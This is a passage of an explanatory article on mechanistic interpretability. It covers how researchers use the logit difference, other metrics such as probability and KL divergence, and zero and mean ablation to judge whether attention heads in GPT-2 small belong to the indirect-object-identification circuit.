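# Logit differences and ablation: how researchers judge whether a component belongs to a circuit

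## Circuits, attention heads and the sentence task used throughout

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations that produce a neural network's outputs. A circuit, one of the field's central objects, is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour, such as ending a sentence with the right name. The components are usually attention heads, and even a small language model has more than a hundred of them. To judge whether a head belongs to a circuit, researchers ablate it, which means they replace its output while the model runs, and measure how much the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one changes. They usually measure this preference with the logit difference.

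Most of the founding experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and used small models, especially GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. In the best-known work, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley traced how GPT-2 small picks out the right person in a short sentence. The model has about 117 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards, but researchers still use it in experiments. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition in locating circuits, lists it beside three newer models, the largest with eight billion parameters.

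### From tokens to logits

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 small turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that encodes the token and its position in the text. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Twelve layers then read from the stream in turn and add their results to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream at any point as the original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream does no processing of its own, and layers pass information to one another only through it.

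Each layer of GPT-2 small has twelve attention heads, which work in parallel, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that transforms the stream at each position separately. Only the heads move information from one position to another, which is why research on tasks that depend on earlier words has concentrated on them. Researchers name a head by its layer and its number within the layer, counting both from zero, so 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, from 0.0 to 11.11.

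A head does two separable things. It decides where to read: at each position it computes a set of attention weights over that position and all earlier ones, which are never negative and sum to one. The full table of these weights is the head's attention pattern. The head also determines what to move. It transforms the vector at each position it reads from, multiplies the result by the attention weight, and adds up the products. In symbols, the output at position *i* is

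y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j)

where α_ij is the weight that position *i* gives to position *j*, x_j is the vector that the head reads there, and f is the head's learned transformation. The model adds y_i to the residual stream at position *i*.

After the last layer, the stream at the final position is the sum of the starting vector, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs (leaving aside some constant terms). A final layer norm centres this vector, divides it by a measure of its size and applies a learned linear map. The unembedding matrix then turns the result into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

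Each token's logit is the dot product of the normalised final vector and a fixed vector for that token. A head can therefore raise the logit of "Mary" by adding a vector that points in Mary's direction. The same head output can change the logit by different amounts as the other components vary, because the layer norm's divisor depends on the sum of all their outputs. Wang and colleagues left this scaling out when they compared head outputs with the directions of names, since the corrections they tried were complicated and gave similar results.

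### What a circuit is

The formal definition treats the model as a graph whose nodes are the terms of the computation (heads, MLP layers, embeddings) and whose edges are the routes by which one term's output reaches another. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. *MIB* (Mueller et al., 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, still defines a circuit as a set of nodes and edges in the computation graph.

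An older, finer-grained use of "circuit" comes from research on image models around 2020, where the nodes were features, or directions in the model's internal space that represent something recognisable. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, how this research later spread to language models, with the sentence task of Wang and colleagues among the early cases. Using whole heads as nodes makes the analysis easier to run but coarser, because knowing only that a head belongs to the circuit does not show which part of its output matters.

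A circuit is identified for a behaviour on a stated set of prompts, and experiments on those prompts do not support claims about other text. The circuit is also not necessarily the smallest set of components sufficient for the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in their practical guide *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that researchers typically test whether a set of components is sufficient and do not claim to have found the smallest one.

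The circuit of Wang and colleagues contains 26 heads. Because a head may matter at one position in the sentence and not at another, they count pairs of a head and a token position, and the circuit contains 1.1% of the pairs in the model. It retains 87% of the full model's score when they ablate all the other heads. They left the MLP layers intact in these tests, so the 26 heads are only the attention heads of the circuit. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all the MLP layers after the first left the model unable to do the task.

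### Why an attention pattern is not enough

Attention patterns are easy to display and often easy to read, but they are not enough to show what a model uses a head for. If a head attends from a verb to its subject, for example, the model may not be using it to find subjects. One reason is that the pattern contains only the weights α in the formula for the head's output, not the vectors f(x) that they multiply. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured both in BERT, a Google language model from 2018. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads put very large weights on punctuation and on the separator that marks the end of a passage. The vectors at those positions turned out to be short, so they contributed little to the heads' output. For the separator, larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69).

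A vector's length is also not enough to measure its contribution, because a long vector can point away from the sum it contributes to. *Contribution Weights* (2026) therefore proposes a measure that combines the weight with both the length and the direction of what the head adds.

A second gap lies between what a head writes and what the model does with it. Later components may not use the output, or the same information may reach them by another route. This gap was at issue in an early dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, showed that very different attention distributions could yield equivalent predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the experiment had treated attention scores as independent of the parameters that compute them. The objection is fair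 and weakens the case against attention as an explanation, but it does not show that the model uses a head whose attention pattern looks right.

In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) tested four attention heads in GPT-2 small that earlier research had identified because they attend from verbs to their subjects. They gave the model sentence openings such as "The woman by the window is" and forced the four heads, at the verb, to attend only to the wrong noun, "window". If the model relied on these heads to find the subject, it should now prefer "dusty" to "amused" as the next word. They scored this preference on a scale from 0, where the model continues as if the window were the only noun, to 1, where it continues as if the woman were. The score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model's preference still fit the woman much better than the window.

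Timkey and Linzen also ran the intervention on random sets of four other heads. The subject heads did not have a reliably larger effect than the random ones on the paired-word measure, but they narrowly did on a second measure, which uses the model's whole distribution over next words. The test covers only 48 sentences of one construction, and the heads may well carry subject information that the model also has from elsewhere. Still, researchers could not have predicted so modest an effect from the heads' attention patterns, which track subjects closely, so they have to intervene on a head to learn whether the model uses it.

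### The indirect object task

Interference needs a behaviour with a clear right answer and a clear wrong one. Wang and colleagues chose indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Four positions in the sentence have standard labels:

- IO, the indirect object, is "Mary".
- S1 is the first mention of the subject, "John".
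- S2 is the second mention of "John".
- END is the last token, "to", where the model makes its prediction.

The prompts come from 15 templates, such as "While [B] and [A] were working at the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". Each template has two versions that differ in which name comes first. The names come from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a short list of common words. Every inserted word is a single token, so that each position plays the same role in all prompts made from one template.

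Each prompt has a matching "ABC" prompt with the same structure but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name repeats, so nothing in the sentence singles out one correct answer. Wang and colleagues take their replacement outputs from these prompts.

Across 100,000 IOI prompts, GPT-2 small gives IO a logit 3.56 higher than S on average, and it ranks IO above S in 99.3% of cases. But the mean probability of IO is only 49%. The model can rank Mary above John and still give a third word the highest probability, which may explain why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model and task.

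A simple algorithm solves the task:

1. Find all the names that have occurred (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Wang and colleagues argue that the 26 heads implement this algorithm, and they sort them into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | At the token after S1, they copy in information about the name just before it. |
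| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At S2, they attend to S1 and write a signal that the name is a repeat and where it first stood. |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At S2, they attend to the token after S1, using what the previous-token heads wrote there, and add to the same signal. |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At END, they attend to S2 and write a signal that turns the name movers' attention away from S. |
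| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At END, they attend to IO and copy that name to the output. |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At END, they write against the name they attend to and so lower the logit difference. |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | They do not normally move the name to the output, but take on that role when the name movers are missing. |

The evidence for these roles is good for the name movers and weaker for the duplicate-token and induction heads. The name movers' attention to IO averages 0.59, and in a separate test they copied the name they were given more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the other two types, Wang and colleagues list several checks that they left out for lack of time, and they call three of these heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) "fuzzy" because their attention patterns are diffuse.

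Wang and colleagues tested one prediction of the algorithm without touching the model's internals. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, a second mention of Mary should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the mean logit difference dropped to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. Adding a mention of John instead did not hurt performance. These results support the general account but don't show which heads carry out the algorithm.

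### One ablation, step by step

Suppose that the head under test is 9.9, at the END position. The procedure has the same outline whatever the replacement.

1. **Baseline.** Run the model on an ordinary IOI prompt, the clean prompt, and record the logits of "Mary" and "John".
2. **Cache.** Run the model on the matching ABC prompt, which serves as the corrupted prompt, and store the vector that head 9.9 produces at END.
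3. **Replace.** Run the clean prompt again. When the computation reaches layer 9, discard the vector that head 9.9 has just produced at END and add the stored one to the residual stream in its place. Layers 0 to 8 and the other heads of layer 9 are as they were in the baseline run.
4. **Continue the run.** Let the rest of the model compute as usual from the altered stream: the MLP layer of layer 9, then layers 10 and 11, the final layer norm and the logits.
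5. **Compare.** Subtract the new logit difference from the baseline, average the result over many prompts, and repeat the whole procedure for the other heads.

The stored vector in step 2 may come from a single corrupted prompt or be an average over many, and some researchers skip this step and insert zeros instead. These choices can change the result substantially. Step 4 can also do so, because the later heads read the altered stream and may respond in ways that have little to do with what head 9.9 does in a normal run.

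A drop in the logit difference may mean that head 9.9 was carrying the name, or that the substitute vector disturbed the later layers. If the logit difference doesn't change, the head may not contribute to the task, or another head may have compensated for its removal. Researchers therefore have to work out when a changed score shows that the head belongs to the circuit.

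## The logit difference and the alternatives to it

The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of one chosen wrong answer:

LD = logit(correct) − logit(wrong)

For the sentence about Mary and John, LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John). It is positive when the model gives Mary the higher logit, zero when the two logits are equal, and negative when John's is higher.

A single logit has no meaning by itself, because softmax turns logits into probabilities by

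P(t) = exp(logit(t)) / Σ_k exp(logit(k))

and adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Differences between logits do have a meaning. When we divide P(Mary) by P(John), the sum in the denominator cancels, and taking the natural logarithm gives

LD = ln( P(Mary) / P(John) )

The logit difference is therefore the logarithm of the odds between the two names, and each extra unit multiplies those odds by about 2.7. GPT-2 small's average of 3.56 on the IOI task corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name (a geometric mean, since 3.56 is an average of logarithms). These odds leave out every other word. On a prompt where Mary has a probability of 49%, odds of 35 to 1 give John 1.4%, and other words share the remaining half or so.

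### The normalised patching effect

A change of half a logit is small if the model starts at 3.56 and large if it starts at 0.6. Researchers therefore usually place the result on a scale whose two ends come from unpatched runs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, a systematic comparison of such choices, use three runs. They run the clean prompt and store the components' outputs, run the corrupted prompt, and then run the corrupted prompt again with one component's output replaced by the stored clean one. The normalised effect is

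effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

An effect of 0 means the patch restored none of the clean score, and 1 means it restored the score fully. The two tokens stay the same in all three runs. If the corrupted prompt makes John the right answer, the corrupted score is still Mary's logit minus John's, so it is negative.

Suppose the clean score is 3.5, the corrupted score is −3.5 and the patched score is −2.1. The patch has restored 1.4 of the 7 logits between the clean and corrupted scores, an effect of 0.2. With an ABC prompt, which contains neither Mary nor John, the corrupted score should be close to zero, and the same gain of 1.4 logits would give an effect of 0.4. So percentages from experiments with different corrupted prompts are not directly comparable.

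The formula also covers the opposite experiment, described earlier with head 9.9, where the corrupted output goes into the clean run. Here 1 means no harm and 0 means a complete loss. The effect can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, for example when a component works against the right answer.

Some researchers normalise without subtracting a corrupted baseline. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how language models do arithmetic and check it, divides the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. A ratio of zero means that the circuit favours neither answer, which can differ from how the model behaves on the corrupted prompt. The search for the circuit starts with the 100 highest-scoring edges and adds 20 at a time until the ratio is between 99% and 101%.

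Any such ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is small. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) used such a ratio to test circuits for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. They computed it from probabilities because several verbs can be correct, and they report how far it is from 1, so 0 is best. For one sentence, a circuit of 31 edges scored 0.27, while some larger circuits scored around 80.

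An error of 80 suggests that the circuit has failed completely. But Wu and colleagues found that the extreme values usually came from sentences on which the full model's own score hardly differed between the clean and corrupted prompts. The unnormalised gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those sentences, so the large numbers came from dividing by almost nothing. It is safer to report the raw logit differences as well and to look at the denominator before trusting a percentage. (The order of averaging and dividing also matters when researchers score a whole circuit.)

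### Direct logit attribution

The logit difference has an algebraic advantage over most other measures: it splits, almost exactly, into one term for each component. The final residual stream vector at END is the sum of the component outputs, x = Σ_c o_c (with the starting vector as one of the terms), and the final layer norm divides it by a scale σ. The other steps of the layer norm are linear apart from a constant, so we can fold them into the unembedding vectors of the two names, u_Mary and u_John. This gives

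LD = (1/σ) Σ_c (u_Mary − u_John) · o_c + b

where b is a constant for this pair of names. Each term of the sum is one component's direct contribution to the logit difference. To compute it for head 9.9, a researcher takes the vector that the head wrote at END, forms its dot product with the difference of the two unembedding vectors, and divides by σ. This procedure is direct logit attribution, and it needs no ablation.

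Heimersheim and Nanda argue that this additive structure makes logits a natural unit for transformers. A component can easily add 1 to the logit difference, but it cannot easily multiply the difference by 1.5 or raise a probability by 20 percentage points, because those results depend on what the other components have written. In their example, a component always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. Its score in logit difference is 1 regardless of what the rest of the model does, while its score in probability changes with the baseline.

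Researchers can read the sum as a list of separate contributions only if they hold σ fixed at its value in the normal run, but σ depends on every o_c. A component whose output is at right angles to u_Mary − u_John contributes exactly zero, yet removing it can still change the logit difference. If its removal shrinks σ by 10%, all the other contributions grow by 11%, and a logit difference of 3.56 rises to about 3.96 (leaving b aside). For the same reason, ablating a head with a direct contribution of 1.0 may not lower the logit difference by exactly 1.0, even if no later component changes its output in response.

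These errors are limited because the scale multiplies all the contributions by the same positive number. It therefore cannot change their order on a given prompt or, apart from the effect of b, change whether Mary or John has the higher logit. Removing one of the 144 heads will often change σ only slightly, but removing many components at once may change it a lot.

More importantly, direct attribution leaves out any effect a head has through later heads. The S-inhibition heads, for example, act by redirecting the name movers' attention, and the signal they write to do this need not point towards either name. A small direct contribution is therefore poor evidence that a head is outside the circuit.

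### A head that raises every name

Zhang and Nanda justify the subtraction with a hypothetical head that raises the logits of all names equally. Without this head, the model might continue the sentence with "the" or "his". But the head does not help the model choose between Mary and John, so they argue that it should not count as part of the IOI circuit.

Suppose that the model assigns a probability of 40% to Mary, 5% to John and 55% to all the words that aren't names. The hypothetical head adds 1 to the logit of every name. Removing it lowers both names' logits by 1, and the probabilities become 20.6% for Mary, 2.6% for John and 76.9% for the rest. Mary's probability has nearly halved, so a researcher who measures probability would rank this head as important. But the odds of Mary over John are still 8 to 1, so the logit difference is still 2.08.

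In the formula for direct attribution, the head's output has the same dot product with u_Mary as with u_John, so the two terms cancel in the logit difference. They would not cancel if the metric were Mary's logit alone or her log-probability.

A well-chosen corrupted prompt can have the same effect as the subtraction. If the corrupted sentence also calls for a name, the name-raising head may produce the same output on both prompts, and replacing one output with the other then changes no metric. Replacing the output with zeros would reveal the head's effect. The subtraction is therefore most useful when the replacement removes more than the information being studied.

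Whether to leave the head out of the circuit depends on the behaviour under study. Leaving it out is correct if the behaviour is choosing between the two names, so it is appropriate that the head's effect cancels in the logit difference. But if the behaviour is completing the sentence with the right name, the head arguably belongs in the circuit, and researchers can't detect it with the logit difference.

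### Probability, log-probability, rank and KL divergence

Probability is the most intuitive alternative, but its main fault is that equal changes in the logits give very unequal changes in probability. The table shows the effect of a component that always adds 2 to the logit difference (LD), from three starting points. The probabilities are two-way, meaning they treat the two names as the only options, so P = 1 / (1 + exp(−LD)).

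| Logit difference | Two-way probability of the right name | Change in its logarithm | Right name ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −4 | 0.2% to 1.8% | +1.98 | no, before and after |
| −1 to +1 | 27% to 73% | +1.00 | changes from no to yes |
| +4 to +6 | 98.2% to 99.8% | +0.02 | yes, before and after |

The component changes the logit difference by the same amount in every row, but it changes the probability by 46 percentage points in the middle row and by less than 2 in the others. An experimenter who ablates heads one at a time from a high baseline probability may therefore conclude that none of them matters much. One who starts near 50% may attribute most of the effect to whichever head's ablation happens to move the probability past that point.

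Log-probability works better while the right answer is unlikely, because it then changes almost one for one with the logit. Once the right answer dominates, log-probability barely changes, as the last row shows. It also rises when a component lowers the logits of competing words without raising the right one's, so a rise alone isn't enough to determine whether the component promoted the right word or suppressed its competitors.

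Accuracy and rank are coarser still, because they change only when one token overtakes another. Heimersheim and Nanda plot several metrics for one patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the correct answer jumps near layer 15 and is flat elsewhere. Its probability jumps near layer 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly. A reader who saw only one of these two curves would place the decisive step in a single layer, near 15 or 17 depending on the curve.

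Discrete measures such as accuracy suit questions about whether a model succeeds or fails. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* uses accuracy because it studies when GPT-2 small fails on the IOI task, so it needs to divide prompts cleanly into successes and failures. Heimersheim and Nanda likewise accept discrete measures for confirming a finished circuit, when the question is whether the model still gets the answer right. They advise against using them to find the circuit's parts, since many components contribute and few can push the output across a threshold alone.

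The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's whole output before and after an intervention:

KL(P_clean ‖ P) = Σ_t P_clean(t) ln( P_clean(t) / P(t) )

KL divergence sums over every token in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and researchers don't have to choose a right or wrong answer to compute it. Zhang and Nanda define the patching effect under this metric as the corrupted run's divergence from the clean run minus the patched run's divergence from the clean run.

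Because KL divergence covers all tokens, it also detects the head that raises every name. In the example above, removing that head gives a KL divergence of 0.12 but leaves the logit difference unchanged. KL divergence is not linear in the logits either. If the head had contributed 0.1 to each name instead of 1, removing it would have given a divergence of about 0.0012, roughly a hundredth as much for a tenth of the contribution. Small effects therefore look much smaller in KL divergence than in logits.

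The metrics compare as follows.

| Metric | Linear in the logits | Ignores a head that raises every name | Needs a chosen wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | yes, apart from layer norm | yes | yes |
| Log-probability | only while the answer is unlikely | no | no |
| Probability | no | no | no |
| Accuracy or rank | no | no | no |
| KL divergence | no | no | no |

### Experiments in which the metric changed the result

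Zhang and Nanda tested whether these differences matter in practice. They corrupted 500 IOI prompts by replacing the second "John" in each with "Mary", so that John became the right answer. They put each head's clean output into the corrupted run, one head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

The logit difference and KL divergence both detected the two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the score of the right name in a normal run. Probability detected only 10.7. The average effect of a head on Mary's probability was 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.015, so a negative head had to reach −0.027, two standard deviations below the average, to count. Head 11.10 missed this cutoff with an effect of −0.022.

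Head 11.10 missed the cut-off because Mary's probability averaged only 0.03 in the corrupted run. Probability, unlike the logit difference, has a lower limit of zero, so no head could have had an effect below −0.03. A negative head could count as detected only if its effect was between −0.027 and −0.03. Head 11.10 removed nearly three quarters of that probability, which was not enough to reach this range.

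With a stronger corruption, probability can miss negative heads under any sensible cut-off, so an arbitrary choice of cut-off doesn't fully explain the misses. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the three names with unrelated ones, the original IO's probability in the corrupted run fell to 0.0005. A negative head could then lower it by at most 0.0005, too little to distinguish that head from the rest. Probability missed both negative heads, while the logit difference could still detect them. When the corruption was instead random noise added to the second "John", the baseline probability was higher, at 0.13, and probability found both heads.

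With the second name replaced, the experiment found only one of the three name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads, whether it used probability or the logit difference. The choice of corruption contributed more to these misses than the choice of metric.

Their other test was on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. The clean prompt might be "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted one "The Colosseum is in", so the right answer is "Paris" and the wrong one is "Rome". Meng and colleagues had proposed in 2022 that the model retrieves such facts in its MLP layers at the last token of the subject. Using 145 pairs of prompts, Zhang and Nanda restored the clean MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time at every token position. They then divided the total effect at the last subject token by that at the middle subject tokens.

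The last token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle ones when measured in probability, but 1.22 times when measured by the logit difference. Corrupting the subject with random noise instead of another landmark gave ratios of 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for the logit difference. The same interventions thus strongly support the proposal when measured in probability, but support it only weakly, or even show the reverse, when measured by the logit difference.

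No one knows the true ratio, so the result cannot show which metric is right. It is consistent with the first table, where probability enlarges effects near the tipping point and shrinks the rest. A position that contributes somewhat more than its neighbours can then appear to account for nearly all of the effect. The sharper plot is more persuasive, which is a reason to distrust it until the logit difference shows the same pattern.

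### Faults of the logit difference

The logit difference can rise even when the right answer's logit doesn't. If a patch lowers John's logit by 2 and leaves Mary's unchanged, the difference rises by 2, just as it would if Mary's logit had risen by 2 and John's had stayed the same. The two changes point to different mechanisms, since a head that suppresses the wrong name would lower John's logit, while a head that copies the right name would raise Mary's.

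This problem is more serious when the corrupted run has a definite answer of its own. The model then gives John a high logit, so the logit difference between Mary and John is strongly negative. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that any patch that damages the model indiscriminately will bring its output closer to uniform, which lowers John's logit the most and so raises the logit difference. In the earlier example, with a clean logit difference of 3.5 and a corrupted one of −3.5, a patch that destroyed all information about the names would bring the logit difference to 0. The normalised effect would be 0.5, and the component would seem to restore half of the behaviour. With an ABC prompt as the baseline, the corrupted logit difference is already near zero, so general damage does little to raise it.

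The result also depends on which wrong answer the researcher picks. In the IOI task the choice is easy, because the sentence contains only one other name. But a question about the Eiffel Tower's location has many wrong answers, and Paris minus Rome measures a different ability from Paris minus "the". A component that marks the answer as a city would contribute to Paris minus "the" but hardly to Paris minus Rome. When the researcher corrupts the prompt with noise, the corrupted prompt has no answer of its own to use as the wrong one, so Zhang and Nanda took the wrong answer from the matching prompt.

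The logit difference is harder to apply when a task has several correct tokens. In subject-verb agreement, for example, any singular verb may follow a singular subject. Researchers can add up the logits of all the singular verbs and subtract those of the plural ones, but the result is not the log-odds between the two groups, because a sum of logits is not the logarithm of a summed probability. If the groups differ in size, adding a constant to every logit also changes the score, even though every probability stays the same. Wu and colleagues use the logit difference when the right and wrong answers are single tokens and a difference of probabilities otherwise. They cite convention for this choice, but the problems with summing logits are also a reason for it.

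The logit difference also excludes every other token. An ablation that made the model continue with "the" instead of a name could leave the logit difference unchanged, if the logits for "Mary" and "John" fell by the same amount. The cancellation that usefully removes the effect of the name-raising head also hides this kind of damage.

Plotting the two answers separately reveals most of these faults. The plot can use log-probabilities, which have no arbitrary baseline, or raw logits centred so that their mean over the vocabulary is zero. Mary's log-probability rises in a real recovery, whereas a patch that merely damages the corrupted run lowers John's and may lower Mary's too. In the extreme case of a uniform output over GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, Mary's log-probability would be −10.8, far below the −3.5 that corresponds to the probability of 0.03 in Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs.

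KL divergence covers the tokens that the logit difference omits. It also counts a score above the full model's as a deviation, not an improvement. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics for every experiment, since each takes little extra computation once the model has run, and treating agreement among them as stronger evidence than any one alone. When the metrics disagree, they trust the logit difference most. That advice is reasonable for a question about two specific answers, but less so when the question is whether the circuit reproduces the model's full output.

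### KL divergence or the logit difference in recent work

Researchers have not settled on one of the two metrics. Wu and colleagues, who experimented on GPT-2 and Pythia models, left KL divergence out of their main results because it was sometimes infinite, for instance in Pythia-160M. Softmax should give every token a probability above zero, but a computer rounds extremely small probabilities to exactly zero, and the formula then divides by zero. The KL experiments they did run led to no qualitatively different conclusions.

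Finite values can also be wrong, and these errors are harder to notice. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, examined the standard code for KL divergence in PyTorch, the software library that most of this research uses. If two distributions differ by a small relative amount δ, their KL divergence is of the order of δ², but the usual formula calculates it by adding and subtracting much larger terms. Rounding errors in those terms can be larger than the result itself. The formula therefore fails when the output changes very little, as it usually does when researchers ablate one edge out of tens of thousands.

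They scored edges by ablating them one at a time, and counted a score as wrong if it was negative or differed by more than 10% from a more precise calculation. At the default 32-bit precision, 19% of the scores were wrong for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, 46% for a task in which the same model completes a range of years, and 59% for the IOI task in GPT-2 medium.

These errors matter less for circuit research than they appear to, because they affected scores below about 10⁻⁶, and the 1,000 highest-scoring edges were the same in all three settings. They change which minor edges pass a low threshold. At 16-bit precision the errors are serious, and only 38% of the top 1,000 edges in GPT-2 medium were correct. Yang and colleagues remove nearly all of the error by computing the divergence directly from the logits with a rearranged formula, so the fault is in the code rather than in KL divergence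 itself.

The case for KL divergence appears in Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, which trains a program by reinforcement learning to cut GPT-2 small down to a circuit. Khadka calls a circuit faithful if replacing everything else barely changes the model's prediction, and takes the prediction to be the whole distribution over next tokens. The score is

f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

where KL is the circuit's divergence from the full model and KL_cut is the divergence when every edge is cut. A perfect match gives 1 and an empty circuit 0. One score then serves for behaviours that otherwise need different measures, from picking a name to completing a date or answering a multiple-choice question.

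Even so, Khadka mostly uses the logit difference to choose which edges to consider, and compares it with KL divergence for this purpose. Khadka estimates each edge's importance from gradients, once for each metric, and then measures how many of the top-ranked edges a circuit needs to reach f = 0.9. The two rankings needed the same number of edges for five of the ten behaviours. The logit difference ranking needed fewer for three, including the IOI task, where it needed 1,000 edges against 1,500. The KL divergence ranking needed fewer for recalling capital cities, and for one kind of syllogism neither ranking reached the target within the 3,000 edges allowed.

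The KL ranking did not perform best, even though f comes from KL divergence. But each behaviour had only twenty pairs of prompts, and gradient estimates of an edge's importance are rough, so the differences may be due as much to the estimates as to the metrics. Khadka concludes only that switching the metric changes which behaviours fail.

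## Replacing a head's output with a fixed value: zero ablation and mean ablation

The simplest replacements put the same vector in place of a head's output whatever the prompt. Write a(x) for the vector that a head adds to the residual stream at one token position when the model runs on prompt x. Zero ablation replaces this vector with zeros:

a(x) → 0

Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a set of prompts D, the reference distribution:

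a(x) → μ, where μ = E_{x′∼D}[a(x′)]

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that emerge when developers train models to reason, compares the two operations by splitting the output into its average and a remainder:

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

Zero ablation removes both μ and δ(x), while mean ablation removes only δ(x), the part that varies over D. If a head writes the same vector on every prompt in D, δ(x) is zero and mean ablation changes nothing, but zero ablation may still greatly impair the model's performance.

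Suppose a head writes an amount r in some direction, and r is 5.3 on half the prompts and 4.7 on the other half. A later neuron outputs max(0, 5 − r), which is 0 on the first half and 0.3 on the second. Mean ablation sets r to 5, so the neuron outputs 0 on every prompt and no longer distinguishes the two halves. Zero ablation sets r to 0, so the neuron outputs 5, more than sixteen times its largest normal value. The head carries one minor piece of information, but zero ablation could make it look like one of the most important components in the model.

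### Zero as a baseline

Zero ablation is the older method. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces it to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most contributed little. Zero ablation needs no reference prompts, so researchers can apply it to any task.

Zero ablation is easy to get wrong in code. Each head of GPT-2 small computes 64 numbers. The layer joins the numbers from all twelve heads into a list of 768, then multiplies this list by an output matrix to get the layer's contribution to the residual stream. Setting 64 entries to zero after the multiplication removes part of all twelve heads' combined output instead of the whole output of one head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared this mistake with the correct version on a copying task that GPT-2 small gets right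 99.5% of the time. The heads' effects under the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and no head was among the five most important in both.

With the error corrected, the ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on two separate sets of prompts (a rank correlation of 0.974). The five heads with the largest effects on one set also had clearly larger effects on the other than random heads or heads from matching layers did. So zero ablation can give repeatable results, but that doesn't make zero a fair baseline, since the neuron in the example above would produce the same misleading 5 on every prompt.

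Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy on the IOI task. They suggest, without testing it, that later layers may rely on a head's average output as a constant bias that they would otherwise have to add themselves. Training fitted those layers to a residual stream that normally includes this average, and nothing in training made zero represent "no information". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also calls zero arbitrary, but uses zero ablation in its main experiments and repeats them with means over corrupted prompts as a check.

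How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters seems to depend on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated single entries of the activation vectors, not whole heads, and measured how well models could still tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, the accuracy losses from the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.988. The average activations in these models were within about a ten-thousandth of zero, so both methods inserted almost the same numbers. In GPT-2, the averages were often well away from zero, and the correlation was 0.541.

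A smaller comparison on heads gave a similar result. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% when the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros and by 36.3% when they were replaced with means, a difference well within the variation between runs. Removing five random heads lowered performance by about 6%.

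These results suggest that the objection to zero ablation is strongest for GPT-2, the model family used in most of the early circuit work. They don't show that zero ablation is safe for other models, since a head in a newer model may still have a large average output on one task or at one position.

### Choosing the reference distribution

Mean ablation avoids the arbitrary zero but requires choosing which prompts to average over. Wang and colleagues used the ABC prompts, in which no name repeats. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so averaging over those prompts would preserve the information that a name occurs twice. A duplicate-token head such as 3.0 writes this information at S2. Replacing its output with the IOI average would therefore leave the information in place, and the head could seem not to matter.

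Write μ_IOI and μ_ABC for the two averages. On an IOI prompt x, ablation with the ABC mean removes

a(x) − μ_ABC = (a(x) − μ_IOI) + (μ_IOI − μ_ABC)

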